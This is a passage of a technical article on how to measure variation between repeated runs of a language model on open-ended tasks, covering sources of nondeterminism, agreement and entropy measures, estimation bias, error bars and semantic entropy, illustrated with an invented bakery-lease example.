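# Measuring how much a model's behavior varies between runs when no correct answer exists

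## What varies between runs, and what can be measured without a correct answer

A large language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the same request can lead to different outputs on different occasions. If a request has a known right answer, an evaluator can mark each output against it. Much of what people now ask of these models, such as advice on a decision or a plan for a project, has many possible outputs and no single reference answer. Researchers call these open-ended tasks and can still measure inconsistency on them, which is the degree to which repeated runs of the same model on the same request differ in a respect that matters. A run is one complete execution of a model on a fixed request, from input to final output.

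Suppose the owner of two bakeries asks a model what to do about the second shop. The lease ends in four months, the landlord wants another five years, and the shop has barely broken even. The owner pastes in two years of accounts and sends the same request ten times. Six runs recommend signing the new lease (A), three recommend closing the shop (B), and one recommends asking the landlord for a single extra year (C). All ten replies are worded differently. There is no correct answer to check them against, and there still won't be one in five years, because the owner will learn only how the chosen option turned out.

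The bakery example is invented, but splits like this are common. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgments about healthcare, queried 19 model configurations ten times per condition and counted how often each gave its most common answer on a rating scale. The median ranged from 63% to 84% depending on the question, so the bakery's 60% is slightly below that range. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) is closer to the bakery example. It used one model call to write advice in words and another to translate the advice into quantities, and repeated each step to find out which one added the variation. Most of it arose when the model wrote new advice to the same prompt.

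Stronger models still vary between runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) is a benchmark of software engineering tasks on which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score highest. Only 26 of its 699 model-task pairs earned full credit on all five runs, and 14 earned zero on all five. The other 659 are not all inconsistent, because a model can earn the same partial credit every time.

### Where the variation comes from

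Most of it is deliberate. At each step the model computes a score yᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

It then draws the next token at random with those probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance at temperature T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. Each new token also depends on all the tokens before it, so one draw early in a reply to the baker can affect the rest of the reply, including the recommendation.

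At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score (greedy decoding), so the same request should in principle always give the same output. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* by running five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between runs. On college mathematics questions, GPT-4o, given a few worked examples, chose the same option in all ten runs for half of the questions, but it didn't write the same text in all ten runs for any question. Its score was 88% if a question counted as correct when any of the ten runs got it right, and 44% if all ten had to be right.

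Those models are old now, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones. Two other findings matter more for open-ended work. Runs agreed less when outputs were longer, and open-ended outputs tend to be long. When Atil and colleagues ran the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, the variation disappeared. This suggests the variation came from how providers serve models, though the team could only guess at the mechanism.

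Later work traced such differences between runs to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (the number of requests a server processes together). For one reasoning model, a type that writes out a long chain of thought before answering, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and output length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Both standard deviations fell to zero when the team computed in a 32-bit number format instead of the usual 16-bit one. The outputs start to diverge where two tokens have similar probabilities, because rounding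 can change which one ranks first. In one example, the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point.

The order of addition changes between identical requests because the batch size changes. A server groups whatever requests arrive together, and its routines add numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes, so how busy the server is affects the answer. Yuan and colleagues attributed the changes to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gave good reason to doubt this, because the same matrix multiplication returns exactly the same bits when repeated a thousand times on one chip.

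The lab asked a large Qwen model for 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. The completions first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

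Serving frameworks have begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but a user cannot assume that a given provider has. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still treated the effect as a problem for evaluation. Fixing the random seed does not help much because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the random draw, not the arithmetic. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports sending one byte-identical request with a fixed seed to a commercial provider 50 times; the first three replies contained three different programs. Reasoning models often do not let the user set a temperature.

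An agent's behavior can also vary because its surroundings do. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, calling tools and often talking to a user, whom a second model may simulate in tests. A search tool can return different results from one run to the next, and a simulated user can phrase a complaint differently. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, point out that such small differences can lead an agent to take a different sequence of steps even when decoding is deterministic. A researcher who wants to study the model alone has to keep the surroundings fixed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) does this with ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. It leaves the temperature at 1.0, the default for most providers, to measure behavior as customers encounter it.

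### Inconsistency, sensitivity to wording, error and variety

In the bakery example, the owner sent the same request ten times. If the owner had reworded it between attempts, any change in the advice could have reflected inconsistency, sensitivity to wording, or both. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures these two properties separately, using five identical runs of each task for consistency and five paraphrases of each task for sensitivity to wording.

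The distinction matters because inconsistency can be mistaken for sensitivity. If a model recommends A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, two runs of the same request will give different recommendations 54% of the time. Someone who rewords the request once and sees the recommendation change therefore has almost no evidence that the wording caused it. A study of sensitivity needs repeated runs of the original request as its baseline.

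Changes in what a user reports are a related case. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) starts from the fact that people asked twice about their tolerance for financial risk often answer differently, for reasons that have nothing to do with their finances. An adviser that follows those answers closely will change the portfolio it recommends. The paper calls this input-induced instability, and it could be large even in a model that always gives the same output for the same input.

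Variation between runs does not measure error. If all ten runs had recommended A, they would have been consistent, but A would be no better or worse a recommendation. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, argue that consistency may help to predict accuracy but is a separate property of a model and a prompt. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise measures whether a model reverses its decision when a situation returns, and treats the quality of the decision as an independent question. Consistency and accuracy do often occur together. On their multiple-choice tasks, Atil and colleagues found that more accurate models also tended to repeat their answers when the prompt included worked examples. But an agent can also fail in the same way every time, and an accuracy score does not show whether its failures are consistent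 or vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues contrast an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks with one that has a 60% chance on every task. An engineer can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second agent could fail on any task.

Some variation is worth keeping. A model that suggested the same five names for a new loaf every time would be a poor brainstorming partner, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency is the wrong goal for such tools. In their airline example, however, an agent approves a refund on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two. The customer's case and the airline's policy are the same each time, so the variation is a fault whichever decision is right, because two customers in the same position can get different treatment.

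The bakery falls somewhere between these. The accounts may support signing and closing about equally, in which case a good human adviser might also go either way. But an owner who sends the request once sees a single confident recommendation and no hint of the split, which seems harder to defend. No formula can determine whether a difference between runs matters, because that depends on what the output is for.

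### Reliability and validity

Two terms from the theory of measurement help in judging any number that comes out of this. A measure is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. It is valid if it reflects what it is meant to reflect. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too heavy is reliable and not valid. (Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" for a property of agents, covering consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the ability to predict one's own failures. That is a different use of the word.)

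Reliability can be checked without a correct answer. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models two surveys about what the world is like, ten times each. The answers can't be marked right or wrong, but each model's scores on the 18-item survey varied little between runs. Scores on the 42-question survey also distinguished the models reliably, though less well. The surveys can therefore be used to compare models, whatever one thinks a model's "worldview" is.

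Variation between runs was noise in that study, but for the baker it is the quantity being measured. Testing how reliable that measurement is requires a second batch of ten runs, which may look rather different from the first. If each run has a 60% chance of recommending A, a new batch will contain four to eight A's about nine times in ten. Ten runs are enough to show that the advice is divided but give only a rough idea of how divided.

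The measurement itself can add noise, particularly when a language model judges whether runs are equivalent or scores them. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, estimated both the variation between runs and the noise from the judge. Three complete reruns, each with a fresh environment, simulated user and agent, gave success rates with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Scoring one fixed set of recorded runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79, so the judge alone produced about as much variation as complete reruns did. The comparison is rough because each test had only three repeats and the two models were configured differently in the two tests. The figures are also small partly because they describe an average over many tasks, which could stay the same even if an agent succeeded and failed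 on different tasks in each run.

Validity is harder to establish because a measure has to be compared with something outside the runs. Wu and colleagues used human judgment. They generated ten responses to each of 100 prompts, had 2,976 people rate how similar pairs of responses were in meaning, and found that commonly used automatic measures typically matched those ratings poorly. On tasks that have test results, a measure can be compared with those instead. A good match shows that the measure predicts correctness, which is useful but not quite the purpose of a measure of inconsistency.

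### Collect, compare, summarize

Methods for measuring inconsistency from repeated runs all involve the same three steps: collecting several runs of one request, deciding which of them count as the same, and reducing the result to a number.

How the runs are collected determines what the result measures. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, and they warn that their results may therefore be too favorable to agents that work best at a higher temperature. A study at the provider's default temperature measures something closer to what a customer wants to know. The number of runs also matters, and ten is a common choice more because of cost than because it gives a precise estimate of the odds.

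Most of the difficulty lies in comparing the runs. This requires an equivalence criterion, a rule for when two runs count as the same, and the choice of rule can determine the result. If the wording must be identical, the baker's ten runs are ten different answers. If only the recommendation must match, they form three groups of six, three and one. An owner who only wants to know whether to give the staff notice this spring might combine A and C, since both keep the shop open for now, and count seven runs against three.

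The same thing happens with real data. In one task that Atil and colleagues used, the model chooses which edit of a film or band title is funny. GPT-4o, shown worked examples, picked the same option in all ten runs on 95% of the questions, but its ten replies were not worded identically on any question. A short program can extract the chosen letter from a multiple-choice answer, but a person or a model has to read free-form advice to decide what each reply recommends.

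A simple summary is the share of runs that give the most common answer, which is 60% for the baker. Others are the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs of runs that count as equivalent, and the entropy of the groups, which rises as the runs spread more evenly over more answers.

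## From a set of runs to a number: agreement, entropy and spread

Suppose someone has correctly sorted the baker's ten replies into six for signing the lease (A), three for closing the shop (B) and one for a single extra year (C). Several formulas turn these counts into a number. They can rank the same models in opposite orders, and some give a lower figure because there were few runs.

### Agreement, entropy and the effective number of answers

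The agreement rate counts pairs of runs. If nᵢ of the n runs give answer i, then

agreement rate = Σᵢ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Ten runs make 90 ordered pairs. The six A's form 30 agreeing pairs, the three B's form 6 and the single C forms none, so 36 of the 90 pairs agree, a rate of 0.40. Squaring the observed shares and adding them gives 0.46 instead, because this also pairs each run with itself and so adds ten pairs that always agree (46 out of 100). Adding the squares is right only when the shares are the model's true probabilities, as in the earlier calculation that two runs would differ 54% of the time.

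Entropy uses the share pᵢ of runs that give each answer:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the baker, A contributes 0.306, B contributes 0.361 and C contributes 0.230. The total is 0.898 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, or 1.30 bits in base 2. Entropy is zero when all the runs agree and reaches ln n when all n runs differ. Rare answers count heavily, so the single C adds three quarters as much as the six A's do.

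The exponential of entropy is easier to interpret. For the baker it is about 2.45, so the advice is as varied as if the model chose evenly among roughly two and a half answers. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used this effective number to compare the variety of factual claims from 27 language models. They preferred it to entropy, which is logarithmic, because a model that scores twice as high has twice the variety.

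Ecologists have long counted species this way, using a family of effective numbers called Hill numbers. According to *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026), these numbers differ in how much weight they give to rare species. For the baker's shares, the plain count of answers is 3, the exponential of entropy is 2.45, the inverse of the summed squares is 2.17, and the inverse of the largest share is 1.67.

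The choice of formula can reverse a comparison, as three possible splits of ten runs show:

| Split of ten runs | Most common answer | Agreement rate | Entropy (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 3 / 1 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.898 | 2.45 |
| 5 / 5 | 50% | 0.44 | 0.693 | 2.00 |
| 7 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 70% | 0.47 | 0.940 | 2.56 |

The 7/1/1/1 split is the most consistent of the three by agreement rate but the least consistent by entropy, because its three stray answers raise the entropy. I don't think either ranking is wrong. Entropy is more useful to someone who worries about the occasional odd recommendation, while agreement rate is more useful to someone who wants to know whether two customers would get the same recommendation.

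A count of the groups is too coarse to use alone. Ten runs split 8/1/1 or 4/3/3 form three groups either way, but the entropies are 0.64 and 1.09 nats. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how an agent's memory affects the variety of its responses, reports entropy alongside the count for this reason.

None of these figures shows which answer was most common. If six runs had recommended closing and three had recommended signing, every number in the table's top row would be the same, though the baker would probably have done something different. A study that publishes only the agreement rate or the entropy omits this information, and adding the counts takes almost no effort.

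### Spread around an average

The formulas so far also treat every difference as equally large. Asking for one more year is closer to closing the shop than signing for five years is, but the formulas count A, B and C only as three different answers. To measure how far apart the runs are, an embedding model can convert each run's text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get nearby vectors. The spread is then the mean squared distance between the runs' vectors and their average.

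This is closely related to comparing runs in pairs. Let X and Y be two independent draws from the same model, and let μ be the true average. Then

E‖X − Y‖² = E‖X − μ‖² + E‖Y − μ‖² − 2E[(X − μ)·(Y − μ)] = 2E‖X − μ‖²

The cross term is zero because X and Y are independent and both have mean μ. So the mean squared distance to the average is half the mean squared distance between two draws. Wang (2025) uses the same identity for ordinary scores in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, where the difference between two runs on one question has twice the variance of a single run.

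The average of a finite batch is calculated from the same runs it is compared with, so it is slightly too close to them and the observed spread is biased low. The observed spread equals the mean squared distance over distinct pairs multiplied by (n − 1)/(2n). For ten runs this factor is 0.45, whereas an unbiased estimate would use 0.5. Multiplying the observed spread by n/(n − 1) removes the bias.

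Each run's advice to the baker can be placed on a line by the number of years of lease it recommends: five for A, zero for B and one for C. The average is 3.1 years, and the mean squared distance to it is 5.49. Multiplying by 10/9 gives a corrected spread of 6.1. The mean squared distance between distinct pairs of runs is 12.2, exactly twice the corrected spread. If the three B runs had recommended a two-year lease instead of closing, the agreement rate would still be 0.40, but the corrected spread would fall from 6.1 to 2.9.

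Agreement is a special case of spread. If each distinct answer has its own axis, so that all different answers are equally far apart, the baker's corrected spread is 0.60, which is one minus the agreement rate.

Spread has limits too. The average lease was 3.1 years, which no run recommended. Spread doesn't distinguish a real split from an outlier. The baker's runs were split, but nine runs recommending five years and one recommending nearly thirteen would also have a spread of about 6.1.

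### Why a few runs understate entropy

The agreement rate over distinct pairs is unbiased for any number of runs from two upwards. Each pair consists of two independent draws, so every pair has the same chance of agreeing, and the expected value of the average over pairs equals that chance. The estimate can still be imprecise. If a model gives three answers with true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the true agreement rate is 0.46, and estimates from batches of ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.13.

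The usual estimate of entropy is biased as well as imprecise. This plug-in estimate puts the observed shares into the formula as if they were the true probabilities. For the same 60/30/10 model, the true entropy is 0.898 nats, but the plug-in estimate from ten runs averages only 0.78. One reason is that more than a third of ten-run batches contain no C.

The problem gets much worse when a model has many possible answers. With 50 equally likely meanings, the true entropy is ln 50, or 3.91 nats. Ten runs can show at most ten meanings, so the plug-in estimate cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30. All ten runs would differ in meaning in about 38% of batches, and such a batch can't be used to tell a model with 50 meanings from one with 5,000.

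Rare answers can distort an entropy estimate even when their combined probability is small. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) simulated 1,000 draws from a distribution with 1,000 possible outcomes, of which only 141 appeared. The other 859 had a combined probability of less than 5%, yet they were the main source of error in the entropy estimate.

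Smaller batches also allow fewer possible values. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) computed entropy from five runs, which gives only seven possible values. They argue that this coarse scale does little harm on tasks with short, definite answers, because the most informative distinction is between full agreement and any disagreement. But full agreement in five runs is weak evidence that a model always gives the same answer. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will give it in all five runs in 59% of batches.

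Using the same number of runs for every model can make the difference in how much they vary look too small. Wright and colleagues point out that a sample of a given size may capture nearly everything a repetitive model produces but miss much of what a varied one does. They therefore estimate how much of each model's distribution its sample covers, then discard data at random until all the models have the same coverage.

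### Estimating the meanings that did not appear

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, try to correct the entropy by estimating how many meanings the runs missed. They show why this is needed with a model whose second most common meaning is half as likely as its most common, the third a third as likely, and so on. If there are more than four meanings, the rarest should appear less than once in ten runs on average.

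The correction starts from the meanings that appeared exactly once. If there are many of these, more probably remain unseen. An old estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next run will bring a new meaning at f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of meanings seen once. For the baker this is 1/10, so the ten runs cover an estimated 90% of the distribution. McCabe and colleagues then divide the number of meanings seen, k, by this coverage:

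estimated number of meanings = k / (1 − f₁/n) = 3 / 0.9 = 3.33

This step seems shaky to me because it treats the share of probability covered as the share of meanings seen. The two are equal only in special cases, such as when all meanings are equally likely. In the simulation with 1,000 outcomes, the 141 that appeared covered 95% of the probability. Dividing 141 by 0.95 gives about 148, far below 1,000.

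The estimate also fails when every run has a different meaning, because the coverage is then zero. So McCabe and colleagues add another estimate, which links the runs in a network. The strength of each link is the probability that the two runs imply each other, according to an entailment model (a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another). They then calculate the number of clusters in the network, which can be a fraction. The final "hybrid" estimate is the larger of the two counts, or the network's count when all the runs differ in meaning.

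The last step puts this into the entropy formula. Let Ĉ be the number of meanings seen divided by the hybrid estimate. Then

corrected H = −Σᵢ Ĉpᵢ ln(Ĉpᵢ) / [1 − (1 − Ĉpᵢ)ⁿ]

Multiplying by Ĉ shrinks the observed shares to leave room for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that share appears at least once in n runs. This chance is small for rare meanings, so dividing by it gives extra weight to the rare meanings that did appear, to make up for those that did not. If the network's count for the baker is no higher than 3.33, the entropy rises from 0.898 to 1.06 nats and the effective number from 2.45 to 2.88.

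To test the method, McCabe and colleagues ran five small models (up to 12 billion parameters) on four sets of short-answer questions. The true entropy of a model's answers is unknown, so they used an estimate from 100 runs as the target and checked how close each method came with ten runs. The hybrid had the lowest mean squared error for all 20 combinations of model and question set. The gain was largest on biomedical questions, where the plug-in error ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 and the hybrid's from 0.69 to 0.83.

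That is a clear improvement, but a mean squared error of 0.8 still means a typical error of about 0.9 nats, as large as the baker's whole entropy. The target is also a plug-in estimate, so it is probably somewhat low.

The correction can also overshoot. On three questions, one model gave the same answer in nearly all 100 runs, but a rare second answer appeared among the first ten. The corrected entropy was about ten times too high.

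Long open-ended outputs would be a harder test. A strict rule for equivalence may put every run in its own group, and the estimate then depends entirely on the network, whose count cannot exceed the number of runs. If two of ten runs match, the first formula applies again and gives 9 / 0.2 = 45 meanings. A single decision about one pair can therefore move the estimate from ten or fewer to 45. A rule that wrongly splits one meaning in two creates extra meanings seen only once, and these raise the correction's estimate of how many meanings remain unseen. McCabe and colleagues held the groups fixed, and they acknowledge that wrongly splitting them can increase entropy.

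Some entropy estimators are more accurate than the plug-in estimate, but none is best in every case. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, compared eight estimators on simulated batches of ten runs. When there were more equally likely meanings than runs, the plug-in estimate had a typical error of 1.39 nats, compared with 0.49 for their new method. When there were no more meanings than runs, the gap was much smaller, with errors of 0.33 and 0.25. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) also found that the best estimator changed with the sample size and the number of categories. The user rarely knows the number of categories in advance, and McCabe and Huang note that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general. With only ten runs, the agreement rate is safer to report than an entropy estimate.

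### Error bars across many tasks

Most studies cover many tasks and report an average. Suppose a researcher sends 100 business questions to a model ten times each. The resulting 1,000 runs are not independent observations, because the ten runs of each question share whatever makes that question easy or hard. If the conclusion is meant to apply to business questions in general, the sample size is 100.

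Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the arithmetic for average scores. With N tasks and K runs of each,

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / N

More runs per task reduce only the part of the variance that comes from differences between runs, while more tasks also reduce the part that comes from differences between tasks. In Miller's example, the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the variance by a third, six cut it by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

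For inconsistency too, the researcher should calculate one agreement rate per task and treat the 100 rates as the data. The standard error of their average is their standard deviation divided by √100. The researcher can also use the bootstrap, which means drawing tasks at random with replacement, recalculating the average, and repeating this many times to see how much the average varies. Wright and colleagues bootstrapped over 155 topics to get their confidence intervals.

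Resampling runs within a task makes agreement look higher than it is, because the new batch will usually contain copies of the same run, and a copy always agrees with its original. For the baker, the resampled agreement rates would average 0.46 when the actual rate is 0.40.

Tasks can be related too. If twenty questions concern the same shop, the researcher should resample shops rather than individual questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) handles such groups with a mixed-effects model, which gives each group its own baseline. With few tasks, the standard formulas become unreliable even after an adjustment for groups. In the simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian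 model that included the grouping remained reliable.

Adding tasks does not remove the bias from having few runs. If the entropy estimate is too low on every task, the average is too low as well, and using 1,000 tasks only shrinks the error bar around the wrong value. Wang shows the same problem for a related quantity, how much the gap between two models varies across math questions. With five runs per question and no correction, the typical error was 70% even with 2,000 questions.

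Averages over K runs differ from task to task partly because the tasks differ and partly because of leftover noise from the runs. To correct for this noise, Wang subtracts 1/K of the variance between runs from the variance of the averages across tasks.

Omitting the subtraction of leftover noise can distort the intraclass correlation, a popular summary that measures the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend it for agents and calculated it with up to 64 runs per question. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools, their figure for GPT-4o fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean, but their formula omits the subtraction. Adding the leftover noise to their 64-run result predicts 0.48, 0.40 and 0.35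 for two, four and eight runs, compared with the 0.43, 0.38 and 0.34 they reported.

The intraclass correlation has a deeper problem as a measure of inconsistency, because it also rises when tasks differ more in difficulty. Mustahsan and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 was more consistent than GPT-4o because it scored 0.63 on the same questions, about twice GPT-4o's score. But their results imply that GPT-5's variance between runs was more than twice as large (0.094, against 0.044 for GPT-4o). GPT-4o varied little because it failed almost every time, with an accuracy of 6.6%. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting the variance between runs, which is the relevant measure here.

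Even that variance can mix genuine attempts at the task with runs that the agent finished without making one, as *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) points out. The paper therefore measures separately how often runs clear a minimal score and how much scores vary among the runs that do.

A researcher with a fixed budget must choose between more tasks and more runs per task. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for an average score, adding tasks is always better until there are no more tasks to add. This isn't always true for agreement, which needs at least two runs per task and is very noisy with only two. With a budget of 1,000 runs and tasks about as noisy as the baker's, 500 tasks with two runs each give a more precise average agreement than 100 tasks with ten runs each only if the standard deviation of the true agreement rates across tasks is above about 0.2.

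## Grouping answers by meaning: semantic entropy

The bakery figures depend on the ten replies having been sorted correctly. Sorting replies by hand is impractical for thousands of requests. Semantic entropy, the best-known way to automate the sorting, groups replies with the same meaning and then calculates the entropy of the groups.

### Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about content

A researcher who can see the model's token probabilities might hope to skip the sorting. The probability of a whole answer s to a request x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

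p(s | x) = Πᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

The entropy of this distribution measures how much the exact wording varies, even when the meaning stays the same. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. It would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". Combining the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

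Answer length also distorts the entropy. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one, so long answers look improbable and add more to the entropy. Researchers often average the log-probability over the tokens to offset this, though Kuhn and colleagues found little theoretical justification for doing so.

### The algorithm

The method first samples several answers, usually ten. It counts two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, so that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. It tests this with an entailment model. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They gave it the question along with each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a claim, and tested each pair in both directions.

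The grouping is greedy. The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with the first member of each existing group, adds it to a group it matches, and starts a new group if it matches none. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ.

The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

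P(c | x) = Σ p(s | x) over the answers s in c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x) over the groups c

We have to estimate the second formula's value because ten sampled answers are only a few of those the model could write. The 2023 paper averages −ln P(c | x) over the groups with equal weight. It calls the result unbiased, but the result is biased because each group enters the average once, rather than as often as the model produced it. In the Paris example, the printed formula gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33 because "London" counts as much as "Paris". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) uses a revised version that rescales the group probabilities to add up to one and weights each group by its probability.

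Many providers hide token probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also defined a discrete version that uses only the share of runs in each group. For the baker, it gives the 0.898 nats calculated earlier. The two versions produce similar group probabilities. McCabe and colleagues compared them for 20 combinations of model and question set, and the average total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, was between 0.001 and 0.053. Both versions underestimate entropy when there are few runs. Token probabilities help mainly when a very rare answer appears in a small sample, because they give it less weight.

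### What the original experiments tested

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, which are now very old. They used about 8,000 trivia questions and about 8,000 questions about supplied passages, and marked an answer correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. They measured how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones using the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

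With the largest model, semantic entropy scored 0.83 on the trivia questions and 0.77 on the passages. Entropy over word sequences, normalized by length, scored 0.80 and 0.75, so grouping by meaning helped only slightly. Counting the groups scored 0.79 and 0.66. On trivia, the ten answers fell into 3.89 groups on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

In the broader *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and arithmetic, using 400 test questions from each. The models answered in one sentence, without the supporting passages, which would have made the questions too easy. Each model gave ten answers at temperature 1 and one at 0.1, and GPT-4 marked the 0.1 answer against the reference. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations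 of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy over word sequences and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true.

These experiments test whether entropy predicts errors on questions that have correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues looked for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct mutation and sometimes a similar, incorrect one. The researchers state that the method does not help with an error the model repeats every time.

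An AUROC of 0.79 is therefore weak evidence about open-ended tasks. McCabe and colleagues included a request to name a piece of classical music by Beethoven, which has several hundred correct answers. A model that named a different one each time would have high semantic entropy and make no mistakes. The baker's request has no wrong answers to predict, so the test that matters is whether the program puts the replies into the right groups.

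### Where the grouping fails

A model looks less consistent than it is when grouping splits answers that mean the same thing, and more consistent than it is when grouping merges answers that mean different things.

Two-way entailment tends to split answers that mean the same thing, because one extra detail is enough to break it. In an example from Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, one answer is that mitochondria produce energy for the cells, and the other is that they provide energy to cells in the body. DeBERTa did not find entailment in both directions. In the *Nature* study, the method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation.

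Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested entailment models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The models gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29, when they should have scored near 1.

Longer answers contain more details that can fail to match. Suppose two replies to the baker each make ten separate points, and each point has a 90% chance of following from the other reply. If the chances are independent, all twenty points follow only 12% of the time, even though the replies agree on nearly everything. Most of the ten runs would then be alone in their groups, and the entropy would be close to its maximum of 2.30 nats whatever the model recommended. The experiments provide little evidence about this case, because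 the "sentence-length" answers in the *Nature* study averaged 96 characters.

Entailment models can also group together answers that have different meanings. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) applied semantic entropy to computer programs and found that most samples fell into a single group, because the entailment model could not distinguish programs that behave differently. They replaced the entailment model with a language model that judged whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. The resulting family of measures had the highest AUROC for predicting whether code was correct in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

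The entailment model's accuracy also depends on the quality of the text. Kuhn and colleagues checked the model against their own labels for 300 answers from each question set and found it 92.7% accurate on trivia and about 95% accurate on the passages. It was 61% accurate on a smaller sample of passage answers generated at a temperature of 1.5, many of which were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage.

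### When the order of the answers changes the result

The greedy procedure compares a new answer with just one member of each group. This assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z. Strict logical equivalence is transitive, but an entailment model's decisions may not be, because it makes errors and accepts some near matches.

Looser rules make the problem worse. For one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This avoids splitting "1998" from "1 October 1998". Now take three replies to the baker:

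- X: "Renew the lease for five years."
- Y: "Renew the lease."
- Z: "Renew the lease for one year only."

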